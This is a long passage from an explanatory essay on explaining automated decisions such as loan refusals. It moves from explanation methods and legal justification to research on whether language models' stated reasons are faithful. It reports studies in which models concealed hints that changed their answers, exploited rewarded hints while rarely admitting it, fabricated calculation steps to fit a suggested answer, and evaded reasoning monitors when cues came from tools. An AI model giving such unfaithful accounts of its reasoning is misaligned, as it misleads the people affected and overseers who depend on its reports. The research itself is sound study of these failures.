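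Freiesleben and colleagues argue mathematically that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision was wrong. Other researchers have suggested that people could find errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a refused applicant's chance of approval. She would expect the opposite and suspect a fault in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME approximates the model well, the mismatch shows only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, so the decision to refuse her could still be right.

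Counterfactuals have a similar limit. If a lender accepts one of two nearly identical applicants and refuses the other when it should have treated them alike, one decision is wrong, but the mistake may be the acceptance. Similar applicants can also warrant different decisions, since a lender may have to refuse someone aged 17 and can accept someone aged 18. Most models make some errors, so pointing to an error in a similar case gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

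Freiesleben and colleagues looked for evidence that should persuade a decision maker by its own standards, because people usually settle disputes over automated decisions by negotiation rather than in court. The clearest example is evidence that the decision relied on wrong facts. If a loan applicant proves that the missed payments on her record aren't hers, and the model would have approved her without them, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model.

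Facts that the model did not use can also be enough to challenge a decision. A student accused of cheating might show drafts and a version history of her essay. Mary Louis's housing voucher was arguably evidence of this kind, but she had nobody to show it to.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from other models. A lender could train 100 models on the same data, changing only choices such as the random starting numbers, and find them all about equally accurate. Suppose 70 of them refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Then 30 are wrong about her if refusal is the right decision on the facts given, and 70 are wrong if approval is right. Either way, a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues think that lenders should tell people about this disagreement.

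This evidence is weaker than proof of a factual error, because it doesn't show which models are mistaken. The lender could reply that most of them support the refusal. A 30% chance of error seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but not enough by itself to grant the loan. The calculation also assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its model to the others.

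### Explanation or justification?

Even an accurate prediction from correct data may not show that a lender was entitled to refuse someone. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that borrowers therefore need a justification as well as an explanation. An explanation in his sense describes how the system reached its result. A justification sets out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in an argument that supports the decision. (Huang and Grote use the word differently, for the grounds for using a model at all.)

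Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give legal reasons for her judgment, not to describe which neurons fired in her brain or how her mind wandered during the hearing. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score has a similar duty.

In the invented lender example, the applicant lost 20 points compared with accepted applicants because of how long she had lived at her address. That number shows how much the factor counted, but not whether the lender should have used it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using information about their financial and economic circumstances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. To justify using the factor, the lender would have to explain why one year at an address is relevant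 to her finances. She could dispute that reasoning much more easily than the number of points.

Leonelli similarly criticizes SHAP and LIME for showing what influenced a prediction but not whether it complies with any rule or standard. He adds that someone who challenges such an explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. A lender could therefore concede that the explanation was poor and still stand by its decision.

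Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they let a company comply formally without helping anyone. Some of his evidence comes from research in which lawyers struggled to use explanations that highlighted important passages of text, and expected facts and arguments instead. People who have been refused a loan might react differently, but there is little reason to think they would find such explanations easier.

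A justification may not give the real reason for a decision. A lender could write a sound argument for refusing an applicant because of her income when its program had actually lowered her score for something else. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the results of technical methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Those rules might keep the facts correct without ensuring that those facts decided the case. If they did not, the justification would not meet the requirements of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

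Despite his title, Górski wants the right to explanation to cover both explanation and justification. This seems the better position, since a loan applicant needs a faithful explanation to know what the lender did and a justification to judge whether the lender was allowed to do it. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to explanation are misleading because legal and machine reasoning are so different. Most of the academic literature meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, as reported in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

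### Who chooses the explanation?

An operator usually explains its own decisions, and it often has several true explanations to choose from. If an applicant wants recourse, the operator's interests may be close to hers. A lender, for example, gains a customer when she returns with a higher income. Their interests diverge if she might contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to provide evidence that could be used against them.

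Suppose the invented lender also gave 40 points to anyone whose mother tongue was Swedish, and the refused applicant's was Finnish. She would still have 364 points. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €9,000 more income, with no missed payments, or with Swedish as her mother tongue, which would have brought her to 404. It would probably prefer to leave out her mother tongue, because mentioning it could lead to a discrimination claim, and a letter that covered only her income and payments would still be true.

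The lender could defend this choice as helpful, since she can't change her mother tongue. Arunkumar also uses a stricter measure of recourse that excludes facts such as citizenship, which applicants can't reasonably change. Leaving out such facts makes sense for advice, but discrimination claims often depend on them. A program that searches only for changes people can make will never produce the evidence for such a claim, even if nobody at the lender meant to hide it.

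An operator that settles the form of its explanations in advance has less freedom to choose among them. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw their comparison models at random and without regard to the individual applicant, which would stop a lender from picking models that agree with it. The equivalent for letters would be to list every fact the program used, including those the applicant can't change. Letting applicants test their own counterfactuals would also help, provided the lender didn't decide which facts they could vary.

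### What an incomplete explanation can reveal

Post-hoc explanations can be worth having despite these criticisms, as the Finnish loan case in the Dutch regulator's draft guidance shows. The man in that case learned that his sex and mother tongue had counted against him.

This didn't show that he would have repaid the loan, but he didn't need to prove that the lender had made a bad prediction. Treating someone worse because of his sex or language can be unlawful even when the prediction is accurate. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues don't rule out this use of counterfactuals, because they cover only challenges to a decision's accuracy, not to the decision maker's standards. Górski also accepts that a technical explanation can show that a model discriminates by age, which a person could use in court.

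Incomplete explanations can also help people find data errors. If a lender gives only "missed payments" as a reason for its decision, an applicant who has never missed one can tell that her data may be wrong, regardless of which applicants the lender compared her with.

The Finnish man was lucky that the explanation mentioned his sex and language. If the lender had told him only how much more he needed to earn, he would have had no reason to suspect discrimination. Discrimination would also have been harder to detect if the program had used a fact that correlated with language instead. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for characteristics such as race or gender. If the lender had scored postcodes, and Swedish speakers mostly lived in high-scoring ones, the man might have learned only that his postcode had scored poorly.

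## Are a language model's stated reasons its actual reasons?

A scoring model can't describe its own reasons, so a lender needs a method such as SHAP to compute them. A language model, by contrast, produces reasons in plain English when asked. Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The lender could ask the model to explain each refusal and send the applicant the reply in a letter. The letter would be easy to read, but it would be a faithful explanation only if the reasons in it had led to the refusal.

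### Three texts that look like reasons

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It runs a long series of calculations on all the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The finished text shows which tokens the program picked, but not the calculations behind them.

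Some models generate a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace might list the applicant's income, mention her two missed payments and weigh them up. The model then computes its answer from both the application and the trace, so the trace can affect the decision. But the calculations behind the trace are as hidden as those behind the answer. Something in the application could push the model towards a refusal without appearing in the trace.

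Users often see only a summary of the trace, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show, according to Palod and colleagues. Important information can also be lost in summarising. If the trace gave a branch manager's note as the deciding factor, the summary might mention only a review of the applicant's file.

A user can also ask "Why did you refuse her?" after the decision. The model receives the application, its own answer and the question, and generates a likely reply. A good reason for refusing a loan is a likely reply even if it played no part in the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to the process that produced their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. This may be too strong, since Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour. But the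 way a model ordinarily generates a reply does not guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones behind its decision.

A model's later explanation can also leave out something that was in its trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted invented thoughts into models' traces. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer where his name would be expected, because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted it. The paper reports that these thoughts affected the answers but that the models did not disclose this.

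### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of a simple sum with what they found inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that work in parallel:

- A rough path treats the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and concludes that the sum is near 92.
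- An exact path deals only with the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model. They found the same two paths when they traced the answer in the longer conversation, which included their question about the model's method.

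Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through repeated adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. These are separate skills, so a model can have one without the other. The Dutch regulator's example of the square root of 9 also illustrates this, but Lindsey and colleagues had evidence of how the model actually did the calculation.

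### What tracing can and cannot establish

The individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions. As the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains, the researchers therefore build a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret, called features. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement model had 30 million features. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as "the sum ends in 5". The researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced each other as the model produced a particular token, and remove features that contributed little.

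The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly gives the year as 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. This is strong evidence that the original model uses the feature to add.

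Tracing can also show that a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, a calculation it can't do directly. They told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out steps in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to find the cosine it needed. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's steps led to those instead. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

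Tracing is still far from a general way to check explanations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and they don't show why it gave more weight to one part of the text than another. The researchers therefore could not explain why the model used the suggested answer at all. In another conversation, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

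A graph can therefore be good evidence that a stated reason is wrong, but a graph with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the reason is right. A lender would also struggle to produce a graph. Tracing requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a lender that only rents the model doesn't have. Each graph covers a single token, and a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand it. The researchers' examples were also much shorter than a loan file.

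### The hint test

Researchers can test stated reasons without looking inside a model by giving it a reason themselves. They add a hint to a question and check whether the model acknowledges the hint's effect:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, they count the hint as the cause.
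4. They check whether the stated reasons acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In some of their prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern in the examples, and in others an authority figure suggested the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features influenced the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

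In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning traces of two models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where using hints earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than 2% of their traces.

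### Tests of newer models

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

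These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method accepted any trace that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other models to judge. Young gave Claude Sonnet 4 the stricter task of judging whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by phrases and three models |
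|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor suggest that traces almost always mentioned him but often presented the answer as if the model had reached it independently. A trace could mislead a loan applicant in the same way if it mentioned the branch manager's doubts but gave the applicant's income as the reason for refusing the loan.

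DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests the difference may come from his more explicit hints, changes to the model, and his judge's broader definition. So neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Longer traces are not necessarily more faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, while Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness.

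By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part users normally see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information in their answers, but part of the gap may exist simply because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

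*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting than an exam question with a planted answer, which is not much like a loan file. The researchers gave 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included hints about the user's views. Some hints summarized those views plainly, and others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, that only implied them. The researchers put some hints in the user's message and presented others as if a software tool had fetched them.

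The researchers checked whether the traces for answers that took the user's side included a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user. For all 15 models, such statements appeared less often when the hint came from a tool than when it was in the message, although the text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The statements also appeared less often for every model when the hint was only implied.

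Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by chance, since there were only two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side in each condition. If a hint had no effect, there was nothing to disclose in the trace. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position without a hint. But if models ignore tool results more often than messages, chance matches could still explain part of the difference.

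The result is worrying for a lender because much of a language model's information about an applicant would come from tools that fetch bank statements, emails and notes. Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source reduced the difference between messages and tools for only seven of them, sometimes because the models disclosed less about the messages in their traces. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by no more than 7 points.

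Both studies used models with public weights, so they don't show how often the traces of the newest closed models are faithful. Outsiders who see only a summary of a closed model's trace can't tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

### When rewording changes the explanation

Hint tests check whether a model's explanation leaves out a reason. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (March 2026), Szeider tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only the wording around them changes. He gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a secretly impossible task. They had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, a model had to describe its current state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

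In some runs, the models could use a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned the system to a neutral baseline. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. In other runs, the models had a neutral tool that checked the system's status, and their ratings changed less or not at all after they used it. The task was still impossible, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded.

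Szeider then changed the tool's description and its message separately. A soothing description with a neutral message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as when both were soothing. In another version, he told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task, but the effect persisted in two of the four models.

The description invited models to use the tool when they noticed strain, so some ratings may have been at a peak and about to fall anyway. Szeider also accepts that the words could have changed something inside the models, and that the ratings accurately reflected this change. He argues that either way, the ratings would be unreliable evidence of progress. They also aren't reasons for a decision, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's account of a loan refusal would change in the same way. But it gives a lender a reason to check whether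 that account changes when someone rewords an instruction unrelated to the applicant.

### The case for reasoning traces

The main defence of traces is that they can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed. They then applied two other tests to the failures:

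- They replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the failed traces passed this test, and in one 60% did.
- They trained the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. If this changed the answer, the step had mattered. For one of the models, at least half of the failed traces that the researchers could test contained such a step.

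Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for the same question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or a visual pattern. They conclude that many omissions are due to compression, but do not claim that all traces are faithful.

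This is a good argument against calling every trace that omits a hint a fabrication, but it doesn't help the applicant much, because she receives only one explanation, not 16. A trace can also pass the three-dots test and still mislead her. Suppose the branch manager's note leads the model to write a trace about her low income, and the trace then leads to a refusal. Without the trace, the model might have approved her, so the trace mattered, but she would learn nothing from it about the note. If the note changed the decision, a letter that doesn't mention it omits a main reason, whether researchers call the trace unfaithful or incomplete.

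A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its explanation of how it added them can be wrong without affecting the answer. With a long enough problem, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long division. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

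Hint tests may underestimate how well traces reflect a model's reasoning on hard problems, because the hint gives the model an answer it would otherwise have to work out. But real case files can contain shortcuts too, such as a colleague's recommendation. A model probably doesn't need a trace to decide on a loan from three facts, but it may need one to compare a family's circumstances with 40 pages of benefit rules. Even then, the trace shows only the steps the model wrote down.

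### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual faithfulness tests work for self-explanations. Many of these tests involve changing the input and checking whether the output changes. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a change may be due to chance. Even a missing comma can alter the answer, so a change doesn't prove that the edited fact mattered. A model may also give the same answer after a relevant fact is removed, because it can rely on its general knowledge. Models have predicted the sentiment of a text even after researchers removed every word that expressed it.

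*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) criticizes these tests as too narrow, since each covers a particular task or shortcut. It proposes measuring how much of the prompt's information reaches the answer through the trace and how much bypasses it. This could show that a trace left something out, but apparently not what. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that detection based on such metrics fails when models are wrong, which is when an applicant would most need it.

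These objections make it hard to measure a model's faithfulness with a single number, but they don't justify assuming that its stated reasons are the real ones. Chance and stray commas could explain some of the 10,276 changed answers in Young's study, but they hardly explain why so many models switched to the particular wrong answer in the hint.

### When an operator lets a language model decide

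Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant whose file includes the note "The branch manager has doubts about this one." When asked why, the model cites her income and missed payments. Both facts are true and are sensible reasons to refuse a loan, but the lender can't tell from the reply whether either of them led to the refusal.

The lender could find out more by running the model on the applicant's file 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the model refused her 45 times with the note and 20 times without it, the note raised the refusal rate from 40% to 90%, and the lender can't truthfully leave it out of the letter. Repeating the runs helps distinguish the note's effect from random variation. To check whether the model would react the same way to any extra sentence, the lender could try a neutral one, such as "The branch manager has seen this application." It should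 use the same prompt throughout, because asking for reasons along with a decision can change the decision.

This only works for influences the lender thinks to test. The model might also have reacted to the applicant's name, her spelling or a remark in an email from her employer. A second model could read the traces and look for undisclosed influences, but Gema and colleagues found that their two monitoring models performed worse the more often a model followed a hint without disclosing it. For the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, seeing the trace helped only when the hint was in the user's message.

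Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. The language model would set out the case for and against a loan, and an employee would check the facts and decide. The employee would then have to explain the decision, and might also give reasons other than the real ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are not enough when the model decides alone in a high-stakes setting, unless there are stronger guarantees of reliability and monitoring.

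The lender could avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from the documents and making the decision with its own formula, much as Leonelli proposes for benefit claims. It could then calculate the reasons for a refusal from the formula. The language model might still misread a payslip, but the letter would show the applicant the recorded income, and she could correct it.

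## Can a model's internal process be reported to users?

A lender could rely on a language model's stated reasons if those reasons came from the process that produced the decision. A self-report counts as introspection if it is accurate because the internal state or process it describes caused it. Researchers have tested whether language models can introspect, and have built tools that translate a model's internal calculations into sentences.

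### Why a correct description is not enough

A model can describe itself correctly from general knowledge alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model may have learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its own design.

A lender's language model could give missed payments as the reason for a loan refusal just because texts about lending usually treat them as important, and someone who had never seen the model could have guessed the same reason.

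*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection beyond accuracy. The model's report must depend on its internal states, not just on information that anyone could get from the input (privileged access). The model must also form a representation of its own processing and base the report on that (second-order computation).

A simple program could fail the second condition even if its reports were reliable. Suppose it printed "my activations were altered" whenever one of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, passed a threshold. Its reports would depend on an internal state, but the program would not represent that state as part of its own processing. An applicant might not care about this difference as long as the reports were accurate. It would matter to her if something other than an alteration pushed the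 number over the threshold, because the report would then be false.

It is hard to establish even that a model has privileged access to its own internal process. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model predicted labels that the researchers had computed from its activations, which looked like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words, before the model had processed them, and it predicted one set of labels at least as well. For another set, they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones unrelated to the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original experiment just by reading the text.

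### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this kind of guessing by giving models random preferences:

1. They made up 100 characters, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats.
2. They drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each character, one for each attribute, such as floor area or ceiling height. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
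3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights.
4. They gave the models new choices and calculated from the answers which weights the models were really using.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not work this out from their earlier choices because they couldn't see them.

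The table shows how closely the stated weights matched the weights the models used, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved their reports about 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

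These results are good evidence that the models were not guessing from common sense. But a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, and 0.74 for about 55%. Each stated weight was also an average of up to ten answers, while an applicant would probably get only one answer.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The models may instead have learned facts about Macbeth's tastes from training on his choices and later recalled them. Such knowledge could help a lender explain how its model generally weighs income, but it would not reveal that a branch manager's note had outweighed everything else in one applicant's case.

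### Looking for a shared cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for signs that a model's decisions and reports had the same internal cause. They repeated the preference experiment on open models and on copies of one model with 32 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. In an early copy, the choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the reports hardly matched the choices (0.25). In a later copy, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

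An operator that looked only at the decisions would have noticed little difference between the two copies. Some smaller models learned to choose well but gave worse reports, which were negatively correlated with their choices and so tended to mislead.

The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with one model from the early copy and one from the later copy. They taught both models in a pair the preferences of the same new character, storing them in a small set of extra weights. They estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to the decisions and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

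They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount, which makes it more likely that their decisions and reports shared a cause.

An auditor could in principle use such a test without having to understand or believe a model's reports. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't reliably classify a single model, let alone a single explanation. Atkinson and colleagues note that a model that reports accurately but scores low might be producing its reports through a process unrelated to its decisions. The preferences were also unusually simple, since the model only had to weigh and add up five numbers.

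### Training a model to explain itself

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict how removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer. They found the correct predictions by running the original model with and without that part.

This kind of training changes the model's behaviour, so the explanations in the training data may no longer be true of the trained model. But Guo and colleagues found that when the new behaviour and the old explanations conflicted, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

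The explanations favoured the new behaviour only when the training also kept that behaviour close to the original. In the exam task, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. When this moved the answer, the explanation tended to move in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the constraint on its behaviour.

A lender could use this method to find out whether the branch manager's note had changed a decision, but deleting the note and running the model again would give a more dependable answer. The researchers chose which part of the input to ask about, so these results don't show whether a model could report an influence that nobody had thought of.

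### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey tested a model's self-reports by changing its internal state. To find the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when he asked it about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought, adding the pattern while the model processed the question.

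A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and identified the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the success rate.

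Sometimes the model failed to report an injected concept that still affected its answer. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also depended on being told what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even the successful answers often included details he could not verify, such as how the thought felt.

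If a model detects only 20% of hidden influences, an applicant learns very little when it reports none. Suppose an undisclosed influence affected 50 of a lender's 1,000 refusals, and the lender's model detected real influences at the same 20% rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 detected planted ones. It would report 10 and miss 40. For an applicant whose case produced no report, the chance of a hidden influence would fall only from 5% to about 4%. Positive reports could mislead too, because a result of no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the model would raise about 28 false alarms alongside its 10 correct reports.

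### What did the model detect?

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had altered its activations. They could not test Claude's internal states, so they used open models and added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept.

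Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they often classified the strange prompts as injections too, and they still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer. Success in the original test therefore has a simpler explanation, which is that a model notices only that something is unusual. The result does not prove that the two models lack introspection, or that Claude would fail in the same way. A report that something was unusual would be little help to an applicant who wanted to know what had counted against her.

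Smaller models may not detect even that much. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) describes tests of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. When asked whether someone had altered their computation, none of the models did better than chance. But a simple classifier that read the activations of two of them could tell whether there had been an alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those two models contained information about the alteration that did not reach their answers.

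Training can make up for some of this. One model Ferrara trained for the task correctly classified all 200 runs, half of them altered and half unaltered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites similar work by Rivera and Africa, in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. These models learned to report a particular kind of interference by researchers. A lender would need a model that could report what led to an ordinary loan refusal, and would have to test that ability separately.

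### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to read the activations instead of asking the model about them. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method for this: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that converts something into a code and then tries to rebuild the original from the code. Here the code is an English description:

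1. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and generates a short description.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. In the models they tested, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

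Descriptions of a model's activations have helped developers find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Researchers saw signs of this in the descriptions and traced it to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote about the lender's model, "This state concerns missed payments, and it is why the model refused her." The first half might be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, so the second half, which the applicant would care about, could be false without lowering the score.

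Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. True claims helped most, and false claims on a related subject helped more than false claims on an unrelated one, though both patterns were weak. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction if it is about the right subject. The rate of invented details did not fall during training.

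Evidence against this objection comes from an experiment in which the descriptions indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this changed the reconstructed activation, and applied the same change to the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the description had identified something that affected the output.

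Šekrst and Geld answer that the researchers learned this by altering the model, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking them by other methods. The objection doesn't show how often the explanatory claims in a description are wrong, because nobody has tested them separately. Šekrst and Geld want developers to present these claims apart from the rest of the description and mark them as hypotheses until someone does.

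### Are people any better at this?

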